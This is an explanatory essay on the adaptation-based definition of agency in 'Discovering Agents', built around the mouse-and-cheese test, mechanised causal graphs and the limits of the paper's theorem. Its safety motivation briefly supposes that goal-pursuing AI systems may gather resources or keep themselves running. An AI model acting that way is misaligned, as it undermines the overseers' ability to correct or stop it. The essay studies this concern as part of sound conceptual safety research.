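# Defining agency by adaptation: the mouse-and-cheese test and what it shows about goals

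## The mouse, the cheese and the idea of agency as adaptation

The adaptation definition of agency is a proposed way to distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that only appear to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. The paper was published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 and uses a mouse as its running example.

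The mouse lives in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it sometimes slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. Cheese lies in one of the end squares, usually the one on the right, and the mouse has to choose a direction before it knows where the cheese is. Anyone who watches for a while will see it repeatedly set off to the right.

A mouse that goes right may want the cheese, but it may instead have a stiff left leg, or have learned to turn right in an earlier cage and never stopped. A longer record of right turns won't help us distinguish these mice, because all of them would produce the same record. We can distinguish them by putting the cheese on the left in most rounds and giving the mouse enough rounds to find out. A mouse that was after the cheese will start going left, while one with a stiff leg will carry on as before.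 We could also change the ice. If it became so slippery that the mouse usually slid opposite to the way it set off, a mouse after cheese on the right would do better to set off left.

### Why recognising agents is a problem

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, took up the mouse example because of their interest in AI safety. A system that competently pursues a goal can do damage in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and many goals give a system some reason to gather resources or keep itself running. It therefore matters whether a piece of software contains an agent. Economics textbooks identify their agents from the start, but agents in software can be harder to identify. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards by trial and error, may consist of several parts, none of them an agent by itself, and its training may run through several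 phases with different goals. Humans can be hard to classify too. Kenton and colleagues remark that a person can be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as easy to manipulate as a tool in another.

There was also a more technical motive. Some safety researchers draw diagrams of a training set-up to work out, before training, what the system will have an incentive to do. These diagrams mark some points as decisions and others as what the decision-maker cares about. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a plain-language account for DeepMind's website, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how anyone knows that such a diagram is accurate. Researchers have often just assumed that it is, and a mistake in the diagram carries over into the safety analysis.

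### Moved by reasons

The underlying idea, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that an agent's actions are "moved by reasons". The agent picks an action because it expects the action to bring about something it wants. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different price. The researchers contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as any object could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

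Dennett's own account of agents concerns prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's main example was a chess computer too complicated for the other two methods, so that an opponent's best hope of predicting its move is to work out what the best move would be. The paper also describes a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Everyone knows which way it will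 go, without knowing anything about maze experiments or how the mouse was trained.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Such a system counts as a believer "whatever its innards", as Dennett put it in the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

This seems to count far too many things as agents, an objection Dennett raised himself using the example of a lectern. If the lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, we would predict that it stays put, which it does. Dennett answered that the story adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

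The rock in the pipe is much the same sort of object, but Kenton and colleagues exclude it for a different reason, namely that it would not respond to a change. Dennett came close to this in the same essay. He argued that if a thermostat were given more and more ways to sense the room and control its temperature, one could eventually put it in changed surroundings and it would move into a new internal state that suited them. For Dennett, this helped to explain how a system's states come to be about one thing in particular. Kenton and colleagues made this response to change the centre of their account, and they leave open whether their definition replaces the intentional stance or spells it out.

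### Why the record of behaviour is not enough

One earlier attempt had already turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing the same track of behaviour. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and supposes that the system mostly takes the best available step towards it. Each family of descriptions gives the observed track some probability. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule then gives

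P(agent | track) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the weighted average probability of the track under the goal descriptions and M_d is the same thing for the device descriptions. In effect, a system is an agent to the extent that a goal compresses its behaviour better than a list of reactions does.

They tested this on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, or turned each time it met a wall, the device description was much more likely. When it took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, the agent description was still more likely, because the balloon was hard enough to reach that the goal explained much of the triangle's movement.

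Kenton and colleagues make two objections to this approach. First, if a system has only a couple of possible behaviours, as the mouse does, its behaviour already has such a short description that no goal can compress it further. Second, the calculation considers only what the system actually does, so it may count as an agent something that is optimal by accident, like the rock. The second objection is perhaps weaker for the rock, because "stays where it is" is about as short as a description can get, so the descriptions with and without a goal would probably be about equally long. But that near tie would not show that the rock isn't an agent.

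The disagreement is clearer in the case of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network, which is defined by a long list of fixed numbers, plays well even without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues would see a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, since "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the numbers. But the finished network won't adapt if the effects of its moves change, so Kenton and colleagues would generally call the training process the agent, not the network.

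The rock illustrates a general problem, which is that anything a system does perfectly serves some goal, even if only the goal of doing exactly that. *Introduction to optimization*, a later essay on the theory of agents, acknowledges the same problem in its own framework, where one can take the path a system happened to follow and declare afterwards that this path was the ranking it was optimising. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* gives a similar example. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Filan proposes looking inside the system, on the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

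Kenton and colleagues consider what a system would do in conditions that have not come up, rather than how it works inside. For example, a plumber whose job is to keep a pipe shut can plug it, but a rock can also block it. As long as the pipe stays the same width, the floor is dry either way, so watching the floor can't show whether the plumber or the rock is responsible. If the pipe were widened, the plumber would fetch a bigger plug, while the rock would not adjust.

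### Policies, interventions and arrows

Widening the pipe is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system or its surroundings, made to see what else changes. Watching alone gives weaker evidence, because two things can occur together without either affecting the other. In a follow-up that shares three authors with *Discovering Agents*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. Suppose someone replaces his grass with a type that needs less water. If Mr Jones then waters less, the consequences of watering were part of why he watered.

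A causal graph is a drawing of such facts. Each variable is a dot, and an arrow from one dot to another means that changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes the second. The mouse's graph begins with a chain from its choice to its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add dots for the rules behind each step: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to lie, and the mouse's policy. They call the result a mechanised causal graph. If the mouse is an agent, arrows run from the first two of these rules to the policy. MacDermott and colleagues call this "backwards causality", because a consequence seems to shape the choice that leads to it. In fact, the mouse has learned from earlier rounds how things usually turn out. The rock's graph has no such arrow, since the width of the pipe has no effect on the rock's size.

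The definition concerns changes of policy, and the mouse can change its move without changing its policy. Suppose it could see the cheese before setting off. It might go left on Monday and right on Tuesday while following the same policy, "go to where the cheese is". In the original world it can't see the cheese, so a lasting switch from right to left does mean that its policy has changed.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues add this condition when they work through the example, but the one-line version of the definition omits it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes it with the words "if they were aware". The paper calls the property functional agency and distinguishes it from anything to do with conscious experience.

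Flint's 2020 proposal, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of end states. A ball in a valley fits this definition because it still rolls to the bottom after being pushed aside. The push changes the ball's position but not the rule it follows, whereas Kenton and colleagues look for a change in the rule itself. They also object that Flint's proposal doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. *Introduction to optimization* accepts that rolling balls are optimisers of a sort and treats agents as a narrower class of optimiser, which seems a reasonable way to keep both ideas.

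The cybernetic tradition of Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby is even closer, since they also thought an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. The usual example is a thermostat, which corrects a room's temperature by a fixed rule. By itself, a thermostat doesn't meet the newer definition, because it would follow the same rule even if someone rewired the heater to blow cold air.

### Definition and evidence

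Kenton and colleagues make two claims, and one could accept either without the other. The first is that agency consists in adaptation, so that being an agent just is being disposed to change policy in this way. The second is that adaptation is evidence of a goal. They present the first as a definition, and they recommend adaptation as a "test for goal-directed influence" because only a system that would adapt can be said to be trying to influence something in a systematic way.

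Suppose the cheese moves to the left and the mouse keeps going right, despite having every chance to learn of the move. If agency consists in adaptation, and the mouse really wouldn't adapt, then it is not an agent with respect to the cheese, and that settles the question. If adaptation is only evidence of a goal, the result makes a goal less likely but leaves other explanations open. For example, the mouse may have first gone right to get the cheese and then continued out of habit. The two views also differ on something that adapts without having anything most people would recognise as a goal. The definition counts it as an agent, while someone who treats adaptation as evidence would call it a false positive. Filan could use the mouse experiment as evidence about how a system works and still reject the definition.

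Some of the researchers who proposed the definition have since loosened it. MacDermott and colleagues call adaptation the most important feature of goal-directed agents, but they also list others, including how much influence a system has, how coherently it pursues a goal over time and whether it preserves itself. They also treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. Degrees of adaptation fit a little awkwardly with a definition that sorts things into agents and non-agents.

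The test's practical value was disputed from the start. Commenting on the forum post where Zachary Kenton, as zac_kenton (2022), presented the work, Ryan Carey wrote that it offers some conceptual clarity but no full procedure for identifying agents, since someone must first decide what in a physical system counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method relies on dividing the system this way. In reply to a question about how much computation the method needs, Everitt said that the work's main value was conceptual clarification and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant". In the paper's more ambitious conclusion, Kenton and colleagues present a precise experimental process that can, in principle and under some assumptions, assess whether something is an agent.

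## Running the test on the mouse, step by step

The experiment needs three binary variables. D is the direction in which the mouse sets off, X is the square it reaches, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. All three are object-level variables because they take a value in a single round. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips on the ice to the other side. They put the cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

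### When going right is the better choice

A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. It may keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or it may slip and find the cheese on the left. Slipping has nothing to do with where the cheese is, so we can multiply the probabilities:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

A mouse that sets off to the left has to slip when the cheese is on the right, or keep its footing when the cheese is on the left:

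P(cheese | left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The difference between the two factorises neatly:

P(cheese | right) − P(cheese | left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Right is better exactly when this product is positive, which happens when p and q are both above a half or both below it. If one is above and the other below, left is better. If either equals a half, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whatever it does.

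| World | p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice reversed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese moved less | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If the tester reversed the ice and moved the cheese at the same time, a mouse seeking the cheese would keep going right, just like one with a stiff leg. The two changes cancel out, so the tester has to make them one at a time.

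In the last row, the mouse gets cheese in only 55 rounds out of 100, down from 70. But right is still the better choice, so even a mouse that cares only about cheese has no reason to change its policy. With p at 0.75, the tester learns nothing from moving the cheese unless q drops below a half. It's wise to go well below that, because at q = 0.49 going left gains the mouse only one extra piece of cheese per hundred rounds, which it may never notice.

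We can calculate this threshold only because we assumed that the mouse wants cheese. If we don't know a system's goal, we can't tell how far to change its environment.

### Drawing the graph

The rules behind the three steps are called mechanism variables. The mouse's policy governs its choice, D, while p governs how the square depends on that choice and q governs how getting the cheese depends on the square.

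The mechanised causal graph has D, X and U in a row from left to right, with an arrow from D to X and another from X to U. Each variable's mechanism is above it, with the policy above D, p above X and q above U. An arrow runs from each mechanism down to its variable. The graph of a stiff-legged mouse has only these arrows, while the graph of a mouse that wants cheese also has arrows from p and q to the policy.

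Arrows between mechanisms are unusual in causal modelling. Many methods assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. In the classic example, air temperature, countries differ in altitude, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. An agent's policy violates this assumption because it changes when other mechanisms do. Kenton and colleagues, who mention the temperature example, conclude that methods that assume independence are safe only for data from systems that contain no agents.

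The graphs come from work on games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, used them for situations such as a job applicant deciding whether to go to university and a firm's hiring system that can't tell which applicants are hard-working. Both may choose their policies based on the proportion of applicants who are hard-working, so an arrow runs from that proportion to each policy. Hammond and colleagues labelled the decisions and utilities from the start, whereas Kenton and colleagues started without the labels and asked whether experiments could recover them.

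As in the work on games, it also matters whether a change comes before or after the players settle on their policies. If the tester puts the cheese on the left in most rounds throughout the experiment, this changes q, and the mouse can learn from it. If the tester instead picks the mouse up in a single round and puts it on the left-hand square, this changes X for that round only, and the mouse's policy stays the same because the mouse had no chance to adapt. To find out what the policy is, the tester has to wait until the mouse has finished learning and then watch many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

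The two arrows point backwards because the drawing leaves out the earlier rounds from which the mouse learned. Kenton and colleagues derive such an arrow for an algorithm that repeatedly picks a slot machine and collects the payout. In the first round, the machine's odds affect the payout, and the payout affects the algorithm's policy (how it picks) in the second round. If we leave the first pick and payout out of the drawing, an arrow runs directly from the odds to the second round's policy. If we then merge the two rounds into one picture, it becomes an arrow from the odds to the policy.

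### Where the cheese is, and how much the mouse likes it

In this model, the utility variable U is 1 when the mouse ends up on the same square as the cheese, so its mechanism is q, a fact about the world rather than about what the mouse likes. Feeding the mouse until it was sick of cheese would probably change its moves too, but it wouldn't change p or q. The mouse's liking for cheese is covered by the earlier assumption that it tries to make U as large as possible.

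Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, separate the two by treating a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as a variable itself. They imagine two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. If each agent had its own utility variable, the two variables would be related logically, not causally, and a causal graph can't properly represent that. They later simulated citizens voting on pollution, and had to add a separate variable for the citizens' preferences in order to intervene on them.

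The bicycle problem also arises with the mouse. A mouse that disliked cheese would go left in the original world and right once the cheese had moved, and the tester would draw the same arrows for it as for a mouse that liked cheese. The arrows show which variables matter to the mouse, but not whether it wants more or less of them.

### Telling means from ends

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese's location, but it presumably cares about the ice only because the ice affects where it ends up. We can check this by cutting the link between X and U. For example, the tester could toss a coin at the end of each round and give the mouse cheese if it lands heads, whichever square the mouse has reached. In the formula, this sets q to a half, which makes the second factor zero, so neither direction is better, whatever the value of p. If the presumption is right, the mouse should stop responding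 to changes in the ice once it has learned the new rule.

The same check on the cheese's place would require cutting U off from whatever it affects. U doesn't affect anything in this graph, so the mouse's policy still changes when the cheese moves. This is why getting the cheese counts as an end and reaching a particular square doesn't.

The mouse would not follow the cheese while the coin was deciding who ate, since reaching the right square would no longer bring it anything. Each arrow between mechanisms has its own cut, made just after the variable whose mechanism the arrow starts from. That variable is X for the ice and U for the cheese.

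Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V "terminal" if it meets two conditions.

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the tester has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds once the tester has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

The coin toss checked the first condition. The second ensures that V changes because of what V brings about. To check this, the tester could pick the mouse up as soon as it set off and always put it down on the right. The mouse's choice of direction would then have no effect on whether it got the cheese, and it would have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved. The arrow from q to the policy meets both conditions and is terminal.

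A toy mouse with a magnet in its nose would also set off towards cheese in an iron dish, wherever the dish usually stood, so it would meet the first condition. But it would fail the second, because it would still set off towards the dish even if the tester always put the toy down on the right. The magnet pulls in the same way whether or not the toy gets anywhere.

A more realistic case is a system that recommends content using a model that predicts people's clicks. If the model's makers built it from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change its predictions. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from the mechanism of people's opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks. The predicted clicks are the last step in their diagram, so there is nothing after them to cut, and the response persists. The arrow isn't terminal, and the click predictions don't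 count as a decision.

### Running the algorithms

So far we have known in advance which variable was the decision and which was the utility. Kenton and colleagues' procedure starts without this knowledge. The tester has six variables (D, X, U and their mechanisms) and can set each of them.

The first job is to find all the arrows, using a method that Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. The tester picks two variables, fixes all the others, changes one of the pair and watches the other. If there is any way of fixing the others for which the change makes a difference, the tester draws an arrow. Six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and these are some of the results:

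- With q fixed at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 switches the policy from right to left. An arrow runs from p to the policy.
- With p fixed at 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 switches the policy too. An arrow runs from q to the policy.
- Training the mouse to go left doesn't make the floor any more or less slippery. There is no arrow from the policy to p.
- If the tester puts the mouse on the right-hand square whichever way it set off, its choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. There is no direct arrow from D to U.
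- If the tester puts the mouse on the right-hand square in some rounds and the left-hand square in others, it gets the cheese 90% of the time on the right and 10% on the left. An arrow runs from X to U.

The tester ends up with the same seven arrows we drew above. An arrow can be quick to find but is harder to rule out. If the tester fixed p at a half, moving the cheese would have no effect on the policy, and the arrow from q would seem not to exist. So the tester has to try other values of p before ruling out that arrow.

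This affects how much work the method takes. To rule out an arrow, the procedure as written goes through every combination of values for the remaining variables, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. In the forum discussion of the post by Kenton and colleagues, a co-author guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That is about right for the number of pairs, but the total work grows faster. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist under stronger assumptions about the system.

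Algorithm 1 runs this search and then labels the terminal arrows. Before labelling, the tester checks that exactly one mechanism points to each object-level variable. The tester then goes through the arrows between mechanisms one by one, marks each arrow that meets the first condition, and removes the mark if the second condition fails. For the mouse, the arrow from q keeps its mark because it meets both conditions, while the arrow from p is never marked because it fails the first.

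Algorithm 2 is much shorter and needs no further experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow ends at its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from q to the policy, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. The stiff-legged mouse's graph has no arrows between mechanisms, so it has no decisions or utilities, and the tester concludes that there is no agent.

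Algorithm 2 also sorts decisions and utilities into agents. Those connected by terminal arrows, directly or through one another, belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a common reinforcement learning design that has an actor and a critic. The critic forecasts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks an action. In their model, the actor's utility is the critic's forecast for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is how accurately that forecast matches the actual reward. One terminal arrow runs from the forecast's mechanism to the actor's policy, and another runs from the mechanism of the critic's accuracy to the critic's policy. No terminal arrow connects the two pairs, so the algorithm identifies two agents.

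A third algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts from a finished diagram with labelled decisions and utilities and derives the arrows that the experiments should find. To see whether an arrow should run from p to the mouse's policy, we add an imaginary influence on X and ask whether we could learn anything about the cheese from it if we already knew which way the mouse had set off. We could, so the arrow belongs there. The same is true for an imaginary influence on U. This is useful for testing a diagram someone has already drawn. However, a labelled diagram shows no mechanisms, so the algorithm can't recover some of the information lost in making one, such as the arrow from people's opinions to predicted clicks.

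### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, under five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 gives the correct labelled diagram. The diagram has the right arrows between object-level variables, labels every decision and utility without mislabelling any other variable as one, and assigns each to the right agent. In plain words, the assumptions are as follows.

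1. Draw a line from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected cluster then contains everything belonging to one agent and nothing belonging to another, including at least one decision and one utility.
2. Whatever the tester does to the mechanisms, every agent does as well as it can on average in every situation, given what the other agents do.
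3. When several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
5. The tester can make any variable depend on the variables before it in any fixed way.

The second assumption is very demanding for a real mouse, which would have to choose correctly every time, whether the chances are 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.501 and 0.499. It also implies that the mouse can find out about every change. The fifth assumption would require ice on which the mouse never slips and ice on which it always slips.

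Kenton and colleagues give four much weaker conditions that are enough if we only want to avoid missing a decision. The graph has to include the utility or a variable on the way to it. That variable has to matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The tester has to be able to make a change that alters the best policy, and the agent has to be able to respond to it. Moving the cheese from q = 0.9 to 0.1 alters the best policy, while moving it to 0.6 does not. They acknowledge that under these weaker conditions the method may also label things as decisions that aren't.

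The proof has two halves, which differ greatly in how much they establish. One half shows that the method finds every real decision. In an ideal experiment on the mouse, the tester makes the floor perfectly firm and always puts the cheese on the right, so that U is 1 exactly when the mouse goes right. The mouse goes right. When the tester always puts the cheese on the left instead, the mouse goes left, so the tester finds an arrow from q to the policy. If the tester then cuts D off from X, both directions are equally good and the mouse has no reason to switch, so the arrow is terminal. The same construction works for any decision that can affect its agent's utility, however many steps lie between the decision and the utility. This half seems solid, provided the agent is as rational as the assumptions require.

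The other half is supposed to show that the method never labels a non-decision as a decision. In their short proof, Kenton and colleagues allow that an arrow to the mechanism of a non-decision might get a mark at first, but say that the second check will remove it, by Assumption 4. Assumption 4 states that no terminal arrow points to the mechanism of a non-decision, so they assume the absence of false positives rather than derive it.

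Assumption 4 permits some arrows to a non-decision's mechanism. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave another containing a thousand. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws an arrow from your policy to the mechanism of the prediction. If the predictor would still predict your choice when the prediction had no effect on the money, this arrow fails the second condition and isn't terminal, so Assumption 4 permits it.

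It does rule out anything that adapts because of the effects of its adaptation but isn't a decision-maker. Suppose a plant's roots grow towards whichever side of the pot is usually wetter, and would stop favouring that side if growing there brought the plant no extra water. The roots meet both conditions for a terminal arrow, so Algorithm 2 labels their direction of growth as a decision. Someone who thinks plants don't make decisions would call this a false positive. The theorem doesn't show that this person is wrong, because it applies only to worlds where such roots don't exist or where their growth really is a decision.

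One could reply that anything that adapts in this way is making a decision by definition, which would make Assumption 4 trivially true and fine to rely on. But Assumption 2 still requires every decision to be the best available, and something can adapt imperfectly. If a mouse went left only two times in three after the cheese had moved, it would meet the definition, but the theorem would not apply to it.

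Another reply is to define a decision without mentioning adaptation, as anything that maximises some utility. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that everything would then qualify, because every behaviour, including that of a stiff leg, maximises a utility that has the same value whatever happens. They therefore reserve "non-trivial agent" for something whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which brings adaptation back into the definition.

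Kenton and colleagues call their other assumptions more benign than the first, because the first rules out examples one might want to consider. That seems fair for a modeller who already knows that a system contains agents and wants to draw it correctly. But Assumption 4 is the most important of the five for someone who wants to find out whether there is an agent at all, and the procedure does not test it.

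### Two cases where the method fails

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the first assumption, and Algorithm 2 gives the wrong answer in both. They think the mechanised causal graph from Algorithm 1 is still accurate in each case. The mistakes come from turning that graph into a labelled diagram.

In one example, a human and a robot share a utility. Only the human knows what the human wants, but the robot can watch what the human does and try to help. Each of them makes two decisions, and all four affect the same outcome. Terminal arrows run from the mechanism of this outcome to all four policies. Because these arrows connect the policies, the tester concludes that there is one agent with four decisions. The tester would also count two mice as one agent if they worked together to get one piece of cheese.

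Kenton and colleagues suggest a condition called sufficient recall as a possible repair. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, an agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own policies for different decisions never form a loop. A loop does arise between the human and the robot, because how the human should act at first depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and how the robot should interpret it depends on how the human tends to act. A tester who found such a loop inside a supposed single agent could take it as a sign that there were really two agents.

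This would help in some cases but probably not in all. If the robot knew everything the human knew and saw every move, there would be no loop, and the two would still look like one agent. Conversely, a single person who forgot their earlier reasons could produce a loop and look like two agents. Treating the human and robot as one agent also may not always be a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a group counts as a collective agent when we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed, and a human and robot working perfectly together might well qualify.

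The other example from Kenton and colleagues has two agents, red and blue. The red agent's decision affects the blue agent's utility but not its own, which depends on the blue agent's decision. If the tester changes how the red agent's utility works while keeping the blue agent's policy fixed, the red agent has no reason to respond, because nothing it does can affect its own utility. No terminal arrow points to its policy, so the tester labels its decision and its utility as chance and fails to identify it as an agent.

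Yet the red agent may have a strong reason to choose one policy over another. A manager who pays year-end bonuses is in a similar position. Paying gains the manager nothing once the work is done, but staff will work harder if they know the manager has a policy of paying for good work. In the same way, the red agent's policy can influence the blue agent's policy, and through it the red agent's own utility. The graph from Algorithm 1 contains this path, but agents cannot use it under Assumptions 2 and 3, which require each agent to choose its best policy while taking the others' policies as given.

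Jørgensen and colleagues describe a different kind of rationality that would allow it, called first-mover rationality. An agent with this rationality chooses its policy expecting the other agents to adapt to it, so it needs beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence others this way and how to change Algorithm 2 to detect them.

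## Deciding whose adaptation counts: the system or what made it

The mouse is easier to test than a thermostat because it learns for itself. A thermostat alone fails the test because it would follow the same rule even if an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room. If the rule is to switch the heater on below 19 degrees, the heater would stay on all through a cold night. But Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have designed the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. So the thermostat together with its creation process (the design, training or evolution that produced a system) counts as an agent under their definition of agency.

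*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat for a different reason. It classes the device as a "delegated system" because the thermostat compares the temperature with a setting but never assesses whether the difference matters. The paper gives it partial credit for feedback, since it senses the effect of its own switching. With the rewired heater, though, the thermostat senses that the room is getting colder but can only keep the heater on.

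Some thermostats are less rigid. *EcoNet* (2025), a simulation of household energy use, includes one that started without an accurate model of how its house's temperature behaved. By day 40 it kept the room as close to the target as a version that had the right model from the start. The simulation repeated the same day's data throughout and never reversed the heater, but a thermostat like this could probably learn about a reversed heater, provided it hadn't already put too much confidence in what it learned first.

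### Trained networks, reflexes and ants

Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems like the ordinary thermostat. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and engineers usually freeze them when training ends. After that, the network's policy would change only if someone retrained it in a different environment. So, as with AlphaGo, they call the training process, not the finished policy, an agent.

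Commenting on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy at all, and whether an ant that joins a fight does so because something inside it represents a wish to save its queen. He doubted that such questions had objectively right answers. Tom Everitt replied that in a different kind of world, evolution would have given humans a different reflex. He therefore saw the reflex as the result of "an agentic decision by evolution", and said the same of the ant. In this view, the reflex's agency comes from evolution, as the thermostat's comes from its designers.

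Everitt contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, and called these ideas half-developed.

We can apply the mouse's test to the reflex that jerks your hand away from a hot pan. If someone built a pan that burned you worse the faster you pulled back, your reflex would stay the same. But if most hot things in our ancestors' world had worked like that, people who held still would have left more descendants, and we would probably have a different reflex. If the movement had made no difference to survival or reproduction, selection would not have favoured it. So evolution roughly meets the two conditions for a terminal arrow. The ant's case is similar, except that worker ants usually have no offspring, so selection works through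 the offspring of the queen they defend.

However, the utility at the end of that arrow is the number of descendants, not the avoidance of pain. Similarly, a tester who studied the thermostat's makers might find that they would build one that kept rooms at 15 degrees if customers paid more for it. When a system inherits its agency from its makers, the goal we find by including them may differ from the one the system seems to have.

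### Can a system and its history be one agent?

Roman Leventov, in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat is a physical system, but the combination of a thermostat and the process that created it is spread over an office, a factory and several years. Leventov granted that this combination is also a physical object under some theories, which treat a process as an object extended through time and any collection of objects as a further object. But Leventov suspected that most readers would find this highly counterintuitive, and thought the paper should have discussed it.

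The phrase "learnt RL policy" bothered Leventov too. It can mean a description of behaviour or a file that stores the description, and people wouldn't normally call either an agent. Leventov wanted to keep the word "agent" for the physical object that acts on the policy. Leventov also thought the paper would be easier to read if it used another word, such as "consequentialist", because most readers already have their own idea of what an agent is.

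Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they call it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Everitt's idea of inheritance was a reply to Carey, but it seems to me the better answer to Leventov, because it doesn't require a strange composite object. Similarly, whether a banknote is a forgery depends on who printed it, but the printer isn't part of the forgery.

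Whether we test a system alone or together with its maker affects what we learn. A doorstop and its maker together pass the test, because the maker would have made the doorstop heavier if doors were heavier. But the maker would have passed without the doorstop, so including it shows only that somebody shaped it for a purpose. That is still useful to know, because it distinguishes the doorstop from a rock that happened to roll against the door. When a network is trained, nobody chooses its individual moves, so the training process does the adapting that a designer does for a doorstop.

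It also matters when the heater changes. Kenton and colleagues say that informed designers would have built a different thermostat, but this assumes that the heater was different before the design was finished. If the electrician rewires the heater today, after the designers have retired, neither the thermostat nor its designers will adapt to the change. We should therefore ignore the designers when predicting how cold the room will be tonight, though we can hardly leave them out when explaining why the thermostat switches on at 19 degrees.

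Whether the system itself adapts and whether the process that made it adapted both matter for safety. A frozen network may be very good at what its training rewarded and keep doing it in situations where that causes harm, including when the network has learned to follow the wrong cue.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped supervise, tries to make the step from training to agency precise. It starts with a diagram that follows learning round by round, and derives a second diagram that describes only the situation after the policy has stopped changing. As in the slot-machine example, the second diagram has an arrow from the reward rule to the policy. This arrow sums up everything that happened during learning.

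Ånestrand notes that the later diagram doesn't describe the system at any particular time, and concludes that it doesn't represent anything in the physical universe. Ånestrand suggests that the same may be true of diagrams of agents in general, which concedes much to Leventov. If that's right, the arrow from reward to policy stands for a history, so anyone who looks for it in the trained network won't find it.

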